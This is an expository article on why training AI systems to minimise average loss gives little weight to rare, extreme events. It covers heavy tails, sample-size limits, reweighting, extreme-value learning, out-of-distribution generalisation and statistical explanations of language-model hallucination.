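# Expected-value optimisation and the handling of rare, unexpected events in AI systems

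## Averages, tails and rare events

Expected-value optimisation means choosing a model or an action by its average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Developers build most AI systems this way. They choose a numerical score for mistakes, then adjust the system to make the average score as low as they can. This works well for tasks like translation or route planning, where similar situations recur and one bad answer does little harm. It is less obviously suited to a system whose usual behaviour could do serious damage in a rare situation. Whether a system that does well on average is ready for such a situation depends on how rare events count in the average and on whether anyone anticipated the situation.

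### Averages as objectives

A loss is a number that measures how badly a system did in one situation. For a model that forecasts temperatures, a common choice is the squared error, so that a forecast 3 degrees out costs 9 and a forecast 10 degrees out costs 100. The expected loss, which statisticians also call the risk, is the average of the losses over all the situations that the system could meet, each weighted by its probability. With $\omega$ for a situation, $P(\omega)$ for its probability, $\theta$ for the model's adjustable settings and $L$ for the loss, it is

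$$R(\theta)=\sum_{\omega}P(\omega)\,L(\omega,\theta).$$

(Where situations vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.)

Nobody knows $P$ for road traffic or hospital patients, so developers cannot compute this quantity. They use a sample instead. Empirical risk minimisation, as van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, presents it, swaps the unknown distribution for the observed one and minimises the average loss on $n$ examples:

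$$R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\omega_i,\theta).$$

Each example has the same weight, $1/n$, so a kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it appears in the sample. If the examples are independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate, the sample average approaches the true average as $n$ grows. This guarantee applies only to large samples, and for an event that occurs once in ten million cases, a large sample is one with well over ten million examples.

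Maximum likelihood starts from a different idea. The model assigns probabilities to what might be observed, and the developer chooses the settings under which the data that did turn up were most probable. For independent examples that means making the product of their probabilities as large as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, minimising the average of their negative logarithms:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(\omega_i).$$

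The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Maximum likelihood is empirical risk minimisation with this loss. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on a training method for neural networks, derives this link step by step. Language models learn to predict the next word in this way, and the method also applies to systems that act. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on learning from an expert's demonstrations, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each action the expert took.

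Expected utility belongs to the theory of rational choice, and it ranks actions where the formulas above rank models. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the probability-weighted average of how good its possible outcomes $o$ are:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

Expected utility depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, as well as on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which averages to 4, so the walker should take it. If taking the umbrella is instead worth 4, getting soaked 2 and walking dry without it 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving it now averages 4.4, so the walker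 should leave it at home. Handling a disaster properly in such a calculation therefore requires specifying how bad it would be, not just ranking it as the worst outcome.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, also aims to maximise an average, the expected reward. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) treats the loss as a function of the negative reward, so that maximising reward becomes minimising loss. In all these formulas, an outcome's influence is its probability multiplied by its size, so the influence of an outcome of fixed size approaches zero as its probability does.

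### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution contains its rare, extreme values. Among adult heights, the few people above two metres are in the upper tail. Distributions differ greatly in how far their tails reach, and Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this with two ratios. The tallest man on record was 272 cm tall and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. New York had 8 million inhabitants at the 2000 census and Duffield, Virginia, which Newman gives as America's smallest town, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000.

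Human height has a thin tail. Extreme heights become rare so fast that in practice even the tallest people are only a small multiple of the typical height. Town size has a heavy tail, which shrinks slowly enough that a few very large towns hold a large share of the total population. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually becomes far larger than the exponential curve $e^{-sx}$ for every positive $s$. Many writers use "fat tail" or "long tail" to mean roughly the same thing, though some reserve "fat" for the heaviest tails.

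The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. About one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion lies more than six above, so doubling the distance makes such values more than a million times rarer. Newman's heavy-tailed examples roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2.5$, more than a third of the values above any threshold in the power-law range are also above twice that threshold.

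Heavy tails change how an extreme total is likely to arise. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of two randomly chosen people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres. Most likely, each is about 2.05 metres tall, because two fairly unusual heights are far more probable together than one extreme height and one ordinary one. If two people instead have an enormous combined fortune, probably one of them is very rich and the other is not. Wealth is among the most heavy-tailed everyday quantities. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026), the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000 individuals, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity.

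The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so the worst attack on record adds little to the total number of victims, and a guess about the next one will at least have the right order of magnitude. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so the few largest fires may account for most of the forest lost, and a guess about the next one may be wrong by orders of magnitude. The two differ in whether an incident can grow by causing more harm around it, which is useful to ask about any automated system whose errors can spread.

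Rarity and a heavy tail are separate properties. A misprint on one invoice in ten million is rare but harmless. The tail that matters to an average is the tail of the losses, and its shape depends on how large the losses from rare events are as well as how often those events occur.

### Anticipated and unanticipated events

An anticipated rare event is one that designers can name and plan for, even if they never expect to see it. They may know of it from past cases or have inferred that it could happen. An unanticipated event is one that they did not foresee, or whose effect on the system they could not foresee. Many familiar hazards are unanticipated in this second sense. Mobile network designers know that earthquakes happen, but it may be impossible to predict what a particular earthquake will do to the masts, the power supply and the pattern of calls all at the same time.

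Matthiesen and colleagues, who write about the radio part of mobile networks, connect the distinction between anticipated and unanticipated events with Donald Rumsfeld's "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". The latter, they write, can come from design oversights, deliberate attacks, political instability and phenomena that science has not yet discovered. Unanticipated events that happen often soon become known, so they can be treated as anticipated, and rare events that disrupt nothing can be ignored. The authors therefore focus on events that are unanticipated, rare and disruptive, and argue that no scientific method can supply the probability of such an event. When an event is anticipated, engineers can at least look for data on it or make an estimate.

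In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that "black swans", rare events that carry extreme risk, can arise even in a world that never changes, because people misjudge how likely an event is or how much harm it would do. On this view, a changing world is only part of the explanation for unanticipated events. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such misjudgements lead to black swans. If they are right, whether an event is unanticipated depends at least as much on the people who built the system as on the event itself, so one design team can anticipate a flood that takes another completely by surprise.

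Robustness is the ability to withstand expected disturbances, and resilience is the ability to adapt to unexpected ones. A bridge is robust if it can carry the heaviest lorry its designers allowed for, while a road network is resilient if traffic can take other routes when the bridge is gone. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) draws a similar contrast, in which robustness aims to prevent failure, while resilience assumes that unforeseen events will occur and aims for quick recovery.

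Definitions of robustness vary. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, extends the term to cover uses of an AI system that nobody initially anticipated. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats robustness and adaptability as separate components of resilience, where a robust system carries on without changing its behaviour and an adaptive one changes it. This distinction is useful under either definition, because a system that can only carry on will fail when an event calls for a new response.

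In practice, a system can also have one of these abilities without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams of trained agents that perform reliably under constant interference but fail to recover when they start from an unusual state, often because they met few such states in training. Other teams recover well from unusual starting states but are disrupted by small, persistent errors in their observations. Good results on one kind of test are therefore only weak evidence that a system will do well on the other.

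### A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day

Suppose a system, such as one that approves card payments or sets railway signals, makes 100,000 decisions a day, and one decision in ten million involves an event that needs an unusual response. The system makes ten million decisions in 100 days, so the event occurs about once every 100 days, or three to four times a year. For simplicity, assume each decision has the same chance of involving the event, independently of the others, although real hazards such as storms and attacks often come in clusters.

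An event's rarity does harm only if the event requires a different response from the usual one. If the usual response also suited it, a system with no experience of the event would handle it correctly by accident. Matthiesen and colleagues include the same condition in their model of a disruptive event, in which carrying on as before leads to a considerable loss of performance.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, remarks that most AI fields might consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, but warns that a good average can hide rare but severe failures. If the system has that success rate on its ordinary decisions and makes 100,000 of them a day, it makes 100 ordinary errors daily and 10,000 in the 100 days that bring one rare event. Mishandling that event raises the count from 10,000 to 10,001, a change too small to notice in the error rate. It would still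 double the total harm if it did as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors, whereas harm equal to ten would barely change the total. The frequencies alone don't show which case applies.

### Three causes of unpreparedness

When an AI system fails at a rare event, people tend to say that it "wasn't trained for it", a phrase that covers three different causes requiring different fixes.

One cause is that the event carries little weight in the objective. Suppose developers train a system on a log of a billion past decisions, about 100 of which involve the event. The system has some cases to learn from, but they make up only one ten-millionth of the average that training minimises. Unless the loss on each case is very large, a model can get all 100 wrong and barely raise that average. Developers who can identify the 100 cases can give them more weight in training.

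A system may also handle a rare event badly because its data contains no examples of it. If an event occurs on average once in ten million decisions, about nine in ten logs of a million decisions will not include it. Giving rare cases extra weight doesn't help when the log has none. If the designers know about the event, they can still simulate cases, write a rule by hand, or have the system pass anything that fits the event's description to a person.

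The remaining cause is that designers don't think of some events, so they don't deliberately simulate them or write rules for them. Matthiesen and colleagues call the attempt to cover such events with synthetic data "a futile endeavour". That may be too strong, since a simulator with enough random variation can produce situations that no one listed, but the designers cannot know whether it has produced the right ones.

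The causes often occur together, but they don't have to. The billion-decision log may contain an event that no designer considered, and the model may even have learned something from it, while an event that every designer fears may be missing from every log. Mistaking one cause for another wastes effort, and collecting more data is the usual example. Going from a million decisions to a billion will probably capture an event that was missing from the smaller log. Going from a billion to ten billion raises the number of cases from about 100 to about 1,000, which gives a flexible model more to learn from, but their share of the average is still one ten-millionth.

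## Why minimising average loss gives rare events little weight

Matthiesen and colleagues use a short theorem about expected loss to explain why rare events have little influence. They conclude from it that a system trained to minimise expected loss will not specifically prepare for extremely rare events. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion also depends on how much harm the event does, what the system can observe and how much it can learn.

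### Splitting the expected loss

Let $D$ be the set of situations that involve the rare event, and let $\varepsilon$ be their total probability. The expected loss then splits into a normal part and a rare part:

$$R(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar L_N(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\bar L_D(\theta).$$

Here $\bar L_N$ is the average loss over normal situations and $\bar L_D$ is the average loss over the rare situations in $D$. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 in normal situations and 50 in the rare ones. If the rare situations have a total probability of one in a thousand, they contribute 0.05 to the overall average loss. If that probability is one in ten million, they contribute 0.000005.

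Matthiesen and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the rare part approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does. They start with one probability distribution and construct a sequence of others in which $D$ becomes less and less likely. At each step, they scale down the probability of everything in $D$ by the same factor and scale up the probability of everything else to keep the total at one. The loss function and the mix of situations within $D$ stay the same, so $\bar L_D$ doesn't change and halving $\varepsilon$ halves the rare part.

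The paper acknowledges that this will hardly surprise people who work in machine learning. It concludes that, for a small enough $\varepsilon$, minimising the whole expected loss is almost the same as minimising the normal part alone, so training provides no incentive to learn how to cope with the event. According to the paper, this holds "regardless of the choice of L", the loss function.

### What the proof holds fixed

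A rare event can contribute any amount to the average loss if the loss from mishandling it is large enough. If the event has probability $\varepsilon$ and mishandling it has a loss of $c/\varepsilon$, it contributes $c$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The contribution does vanish if developers first choose a loss function and the event's probability then shrinks towards zero, but a real event has some particular probability.

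The proposition also assumes that the expected loss is finite. If losses follow a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ of 2 or less, their average is infinite, and the largest losses account for almost all of it. Real damage has an upper limit, so its average is finite, but rare cases can still make up most of that average if the distribution has a heavy tail.

Whether a system should guard against a rare event depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution adds a loss of 1 to each decision and fully prevents the damage from an event that has a probability of one in ten million per decision. If the event would cause a loss of one million, the expected loss without the precaution is $10^{-7}\times10^{6}=0.1$ per decision. That is less than 1, so the system should not take the precaution. If the event would cause a loss of a hundred million, the expected loss without the precaution is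 10, so the system should take it every time. The two choices are equally good when the event would cause a loss of exactly ten million.

The system from the previous section makes 100,000 decisions a day and faces one event every 100 days on average. Over those 100 days, it would spend ten million on guarding against the event. That is well worth spending to prevent a loss of a hundred million, but not a loss of one million. Expected loss can therefore justify preparing for a very rare event if the loss function reflects the harm. Many standard loss functions, such as squared error and negative log-likelihood, measure prediction error instead.

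### The chance that a sample contains no event

The calculation above used the true probability of the event. A learner has only a sample. If examples are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include no event is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

With a million examples and a probability of one in ten million, this is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, the "nine in ten" of the previous section. In a sample without the event, guarding has an average loss of 1 and not guarding has an average loss of 0, so the learner learns not to guard. It learns this whether the event would cause a loss of a million or a hundred million, because neither number appears in its data. Not guarding is the right choice if the loss is a million, but the learner makes that choice by luck.

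The other 10% of samples are misleading in a different way. A single event in a million examples makes the event look ten times as common as it is. If the event causes a loss of a million, the two choices then have the same average loss in the sample. Two or more events, which occur in about one sample in 200, will teach the learner to guard when it shouldn't. If the event causes a loss of a hundred million, one example is enough to teach the right choice.

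More data helps, but a large amount is needed. A sample of ten million examples still has a 37% chance of containing no event, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30 million. If events come in clusters, a sample is even more likely to contain none for the same average frequency.

Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, derive a formal version of this limit. They show that a sample of at most $\log p/\log(1-\delta)$ examples has at least probability $p$ of containing no extreme event, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the event's probability. For $p=0.9$ and $\delta=10^{-7}$, that is about 1.05 million examples. They then prove that, when the sample contains no extreme events, the distribution of the model's outputs must differ from the true one by an amount that depends mainly on the model's errors in the extreme region. The proof assumes that the model's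 errors are larger where it has no data than where it has plenty. This is usually reasonable, but it means that the theorem quantifies the consequences of failing in the tail without proving that every model will fail there.

### When normal and rare cases compete

The small weight on a rare event is harmless in principle unless doing better on that event means doing worse on normal cases. If two models do equally well in normal situations and only one also handles the rare event, that model has the lower expected loss whenever the event's probability is above zero, so exact minimisation would select it. In practice, developers usually stop training before such tiny differences affect which model they get.

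One source of conflict between handling ordinary and rare events well is that both can produce the same observation. Matthiesen and colleagues point out that engineers choose a network's measurements to tell its normal states apart, and that the world has far more states than the measurements can distinguish. A disrupted state may therefore produce the same readings as an ordinary one. Low traffic at a mast could mean that it's three in the morning or that a flood has cut off the district. If the two call for opposite actions, any rule based on that reading alone must get one of them wrong. Minimising average loss favours the action that suits the ordinary state, unless the loss from mishandling the rare one is large enough to outweigh its low probability.

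The guard example has this structure because nothing distinguishes the dangerous decision beforehand. Suppose we add a warning light that always comes on before the event but also comes on by mistake in one normal decision in a thousand. The average costs per decision, including both the guard and the damage, are then as follows.

| Policy | Event costs 1 million | Event costs 100 million |
|---|---:|---:|
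| Never guard | 0.1 | 10 |
| Always guard | 1 | 1 |
| Guard only when the light is on | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Guarding whenever there is a warning is by far the best policy in both columns, even though only about one warning in 10,000 is genuine. Better observation has almost eliminated the trade-off, but it hasn't solved the problem of missing data. A sample of a million decisions will contain about 1,000 warnings, and in nine samples out of ten all of them will be false alarms, so a learner that relies on such a sample will learn to ignore the light.

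Matthiesen and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that a system that is optimal in normal conditions is unlikely to be optimal after a disruption. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no structure that a learner could use. It doesn't show that doing well in a particular set of normal conditions requires doing worse after a particular disruption. A single model can give different answers to different inputs, so a disruption that calls for an unusual response doesn't by itself create a trade-off.

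The other source of conflict is limited capacity. Suppose the right output follows a curve, but the model can only produce straight lines. A line that fits the crowded middle of the data will miss the ends, and tilting it towards the ends will make it worse in the middle. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that giving some examples more weight matters when the model cannot represent the true relation, and is unnecessary when it can. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) uses this kind of mismatch to explain his result.

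Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a version of this conflict in language models. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall facts from them, such as a person's birthplace. In one experiment, 320,000 biographies made up a fifth of the training text, so each biography was less than a millionth of the total. A model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) recalled almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

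The paper compares a model trained on web text and biographies to someone packing a knapsack. The model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces average loss most, and patterns in web text reduce it more than one person's birthplace does. It therefore learns almost nothing about facts that appear below a certain frequency. In the paper's tests, this threshold frequency fell by a factor of about 2.2 when the model's size doubled. Removing some of the biographies also helped, because the rest then appeared more often. When the researchers kept only half of the biographies, the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters rose from near zero to about 37%.

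Much larger models face a similar limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they reasoned better. Li attributes the difference to the need to store facts that can't be worked out from general principles, such as the year a club was founded. By the same logic, limited capacity should matter most for rare events whose correct response is an isolated fact, such as which valve to close at a particular plant, and less for those where a general skill would supply the answer.

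### When one model can serve both

A single model can in principle handle both normal and rare cases if the true relation between inputs and outputs is the same in both and the model can represent it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that unweighted maximum likelihood is then about as good as any method, even if the model will face a very different mix of inputs from the one it was trained on. They also argue that modern models are flexible enough to approximately represent the true relation.

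But their result still allows a large error if the training data contain little information about the features that matter in the new conditions. In that case, no other method that uses the same data can do much better. The result also requires the relation to stay the same, which is a demanding condition in a disaster. For example, opening a valve may lower the pressure on every normal day but raise it after a pipe has burst.

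*Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The ideal classifier picks the most probable category for each input, so it makes as few errors as possible among extreme inputs as well as overall. A classifier learned from a sample has no such guarantee, because its errors on extreme inputs barely affect the average that training minimises. The danger is greatest when the model has a fixed, simple form, like the straight line above.

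### What learning theory offers for extremes

Learning theory does provide guarantees for the tail, but they require extra assumptions. The approach that Clémençon and Sabourin survey minimises the average loss on only the $k$ most extreme of $n$ examples. The resulting error bounds typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, whereas the usual bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a developer keeps the most extreme 1,000 examples out of a million, $1/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.03 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.001. The full bounds include other factors, but the comparison shows that even a large dataset may contain little information about its tail. Keeping more examples reduces the random error but brings in cases that are less extreme and perhaps less relevant.

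The main assumption is regular variation, which means roughly that the tail keeps the same shape further out. Under this assumption, the classification of a very extreme input depends on its direction, meaning the proportions between its measurements, and no longer on its size. Suppose several river gauges all show very high levels, and the proportions between them indicate whether a dam will overflow. The same proportions should still be informative at levels twice as high, so a model can learn from large floods about larger ones that no one has recorded.

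Some methods also avoid using a single model for both extreme and ordinary inputs. Clémençon and Sabourin describe a text classifier with a separate part for each. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, it outperformed the baseline models, particularly on the extreme inputs.

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that flexible models such as neural networks rely on almost no assumptions about how the data arose. This makes them very good at filling gaps between examples, but their behaviour is arbitrary in regions without examples. Any statistical guarantee for those regions needs further assumptions. Regular variation is a plausible assumption for a flood higher than any on record, because the gauges measure the same quantity as before. It does not help with a new kind of event, such as an attacker falsifying the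 gauge readings.

### Doubts about reweighting and synthetic data

The obvious response to Proposition 1 is to give rare events more weight. *Safe Start* (2026), for instance, studies objectives that add a weighted term for extreme risk to the expected loss. Matthiesen and colleagues doubt that this can work for unanticipated events. They argue that nobody can compute the probability of such an event. If so, developers don't know how much weight would make up for its rarity. Reweighting also needs examples, and an extremely rare event is unlikely to be in the training set.

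The point about probabilities is weaker for anticipated events, because a rough estimate is often good enough. In the guard example with a loss of a hundred million, guarding lowers the expected loss whenever the event is more likely than one in a hundred million. A designer who is confident of that doesn't need to know whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten million. The point about missing data is stronger, because it applies to anticipated events too.

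Even when the training data includes examples of rare events, weighting them more heavily may achieve less than developers expect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influenced neural networks early in training, but that this effect faded with further training if the network could separate the categories in its training data. Such a network can classify every training example correctly without trading accuracy on some for accuracy on others.

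Matthiesen and colleagues object to any strategy that relies mainly on a list of possible threats, for the same reason they object to synthetic data. They recommend that designers question every assumption they recognise and plan for it being false. They regard learning during operation as the only statistical approach left, because they have rejected reweighting and synthetic data.

Chang and Sapsis propose a method that partly compensates for the lack of examples. It requires no extreme events in the training data, only an independent estimate of how often large values should occur, perhaps from physics or a separate set of records. During training, the method penalises a model whose outputs don't match that estimate. In a test with 100 training points and one hidden peak, a standard network missed the peak entirely, while networks trained with the new method produced extremes at about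 the right frequency.

Those extremes were often in the wrong place. Across 20 training runs, the location of the highest output had a standard deviation of about 4 units, although the true peak was less than 3 units from the centre. On 25 years of US rainfall data, the method also generated realistic extremes that the standard model largely missed, but their locations were again imperfect. The method could help an engineer decide how strong to build a dam, but it is much less useful to a system that must recognise a dangerous case when it occurs. It also works only if someone already knows which quantity to watch.

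### Language models and unfamiliar cases

Matthiesen and colleagues concede that suitably trained large language models might deal with a large class of rare disruptions, and that statistical learning theory doesn't adequately explain how well these models generalise to unfamiliar inputs. They still expect the most extreme events to require techniques beyond machine learning, partly because today's models cannot match the ingenuity of a human attacker. For that claim about today's models they cite a book from 2021 and an article from 2024, which are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

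The concession matters because Proposition 1 covers only an event's weight in the objective, and a model might learn the right response from other cases that have plenty of weight. Classical theory is far from explaining this, as Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The classical theorems don't rule out that the network will swap the two labels when that pixel is yellow, though no one expects a practical system to do so.

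They then prove that learning does carry over under certain conditions. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, and those features have the same distribution in training and in use. With enough examples, the learned rule will then remain accurate even if everything else changes. A camera that detects people on a railway line by their shape could still work in its first snowfall if the snow changed only the background. If the snow also hid people's legs, the guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem doesn't establish that language models meet these conditions, but it does describe a kind of rare event that should be harmless.

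Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, study a different approach, in which a model solves an unfamiliar problem by writing out a series of familiar steps. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by going through French, even if it has never seen an example of English-to-German translation. They prove that the expected loss on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on the steps, where the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. In their experiments, models that wrote out their steps could solve longer problems than those in their training data, while models that went straight to the answer failed to learn how the steps fit together.

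This is a plausible way for a system to handle an emergency absent from its data. Reading a gauge, looking up a safe limit and shutting down a pump may each be routine even if the combination is new. According to the bound, however, small errors can add up over a long series of steps, and an extra term applies if the steps themselves differ from those in training, as they would if the emergency had damaged the gauge.

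Other recent evidence is less encouraging. Engelke and colleagues report that AI weather models generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking weather, and they list language models among the systems with similar difficulties. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested program-writing models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. More varied training data nearly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar problems, from about 10% to about 19%, but most attempts still failed. These results may not apply to the largest commercial models. According to the study, nobody can measure how unfamiliar a new problem is to a model without access to its training data. An outsider who sees a model handle a rare event correctly therefore can't be sure whether it generalised or had been trained on a similar case.

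## What maximum likelihood and squared error teach a model about extremes

Proposition 1 covers every loss function, but loss functions differ in what a model learns from them about extremes. Two of the most common are negative log-likelihood and squared error. A model with the lowest possible average negative log-likelihood gives every event its true probability, however rare. A model with the lowest possible average squared error predicts the mean outcome, which is seldom extreme even when an extreme outcome is quite possible. Real models only approach these ideals. Language models provide some evidence of how close they come, but weather forecasting provides much better evidence because researchers can compare millions of forecasts with what happened.

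### Maximum likelihood as a distance from the data

Let $p(\omega)$ be the true probability of an event $\omega$ and $q(\omega)$ the probability that a model gives it. As the sample grows, the average negative log-likelihood approaches

$$-\sum_\omega p(\omega)\log q(\omega)=-\sum_\omega p(\omega)\log p(\omega)+\sum_\omega p(\omega)\log\frac{p(\omega)}{q(\omega)}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model, so maximising likelihood means minimising the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are all correct and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

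If a model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and a single occurrence in the training data rules the model out. Most neural networks that output probabilities can't do this, because their last step gives every option a positive probability.

A probability that is small but wrong costs very little. Suppose an event has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the model gives it $10^{-8}$. Counting both the event and its absence, the divergence is

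$$10^{-6}\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-8}}+(1-10^{-6})\ln\frac{1-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-8}}\approx 3.6\times10^{-6}$$

nats per example. The model is wrong by a factor of 100, yet it would lose as much by giving a fair coin a 50.13% chance of landing heads. When the event does occur, the model's loss is 18.4 nats instead of 13.8, but that happens only once in a million examples.

Overestimating the event increases the loss more than underestimating it. A model that gives it a probability of $10^{-4}$, too high by the same factor of 100, loses about 94 millionths of a nat per example, 26 times as much. The extra probability has to come from the ordinary outcomes, which occur almost every time. So if a model must be wrong about a rare event by some factor, maximum likelihood favours a probability that is too low.

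The infinite penalty also depends on the event being in the sample. If the event is absent, the likelihood is highest when the model gives it no probability. The probability then stays above zero only because of the model's built-in form and whatever it has learned from similar events.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect this objective to the false statements that language models make about obscure facts. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training.)

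The argument relies on an estimator that Alan Turing devised. If a naturalist records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species recorded, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthday never appeared in the training set.

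The model has no way to work out the date for those people. It could answer "I don't know", but the people who wrote the training text usually gave a date, and maximum likelihood trains the model to give dates as often as they did. So it usually gives a date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The formal result covers any method of learning from $N$ examples. With probability at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

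$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more confident responses and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so a flexible, well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$.

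The correction terms are large for small samples. If sr is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% with a million examples and 18.9% with a billion. It assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, and that the training data contain no errors. The paper argues that errors in the data would raise the error rate further.

In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. The researchers then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements. A model can therefore make fewer errors than the bound suggests, but only by matching the training distribution less closely.

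More text reduces the problem slowly, because new text contains new obscure facts as well as repetitions of old ones. Suppose the $k$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the share of rare items shrinks in proportion to $m^{1/a-1}$, where $m$ is the number of examples. Ten times as much data would reduce that share by 68% if $a=2$, but by only 19% if $a=1.1$. For text, $a$ is typically close to 1.

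Article titles may not behave like birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier form of the theorem, suggests that few of them are missing from a large training set. If so, invented references must have a cause that isn't statistical.

The birthday errors come from both the data, which lack the date, and the objective, which makes the model supply one anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never make such errors. They say the errors persist after further training because of tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score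 only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points.

### What models do with rare words

It is hard to check the probabilities a model gives to rare text, because nobody knows the true ones. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) avoided this by training models on artificial languages with known probabilities. The models underestimated the probability of sequences from the language, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of rare ill-formed sequences. Errors of this kind barely affect likelihood. The models were, however, small by today's standards.

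*A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1, a commercial-scale model, gave to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) in passages from *Hamlet*. Beyond the five or so most likely tokens, the probabilities mostly followed a power law, falling from about $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$ over the first 100,000 ranks, then dropped rapidly towards zero. The model therefore gives some probability to many unlikely tokens, but this measurement can't show whether those probabilities are right.

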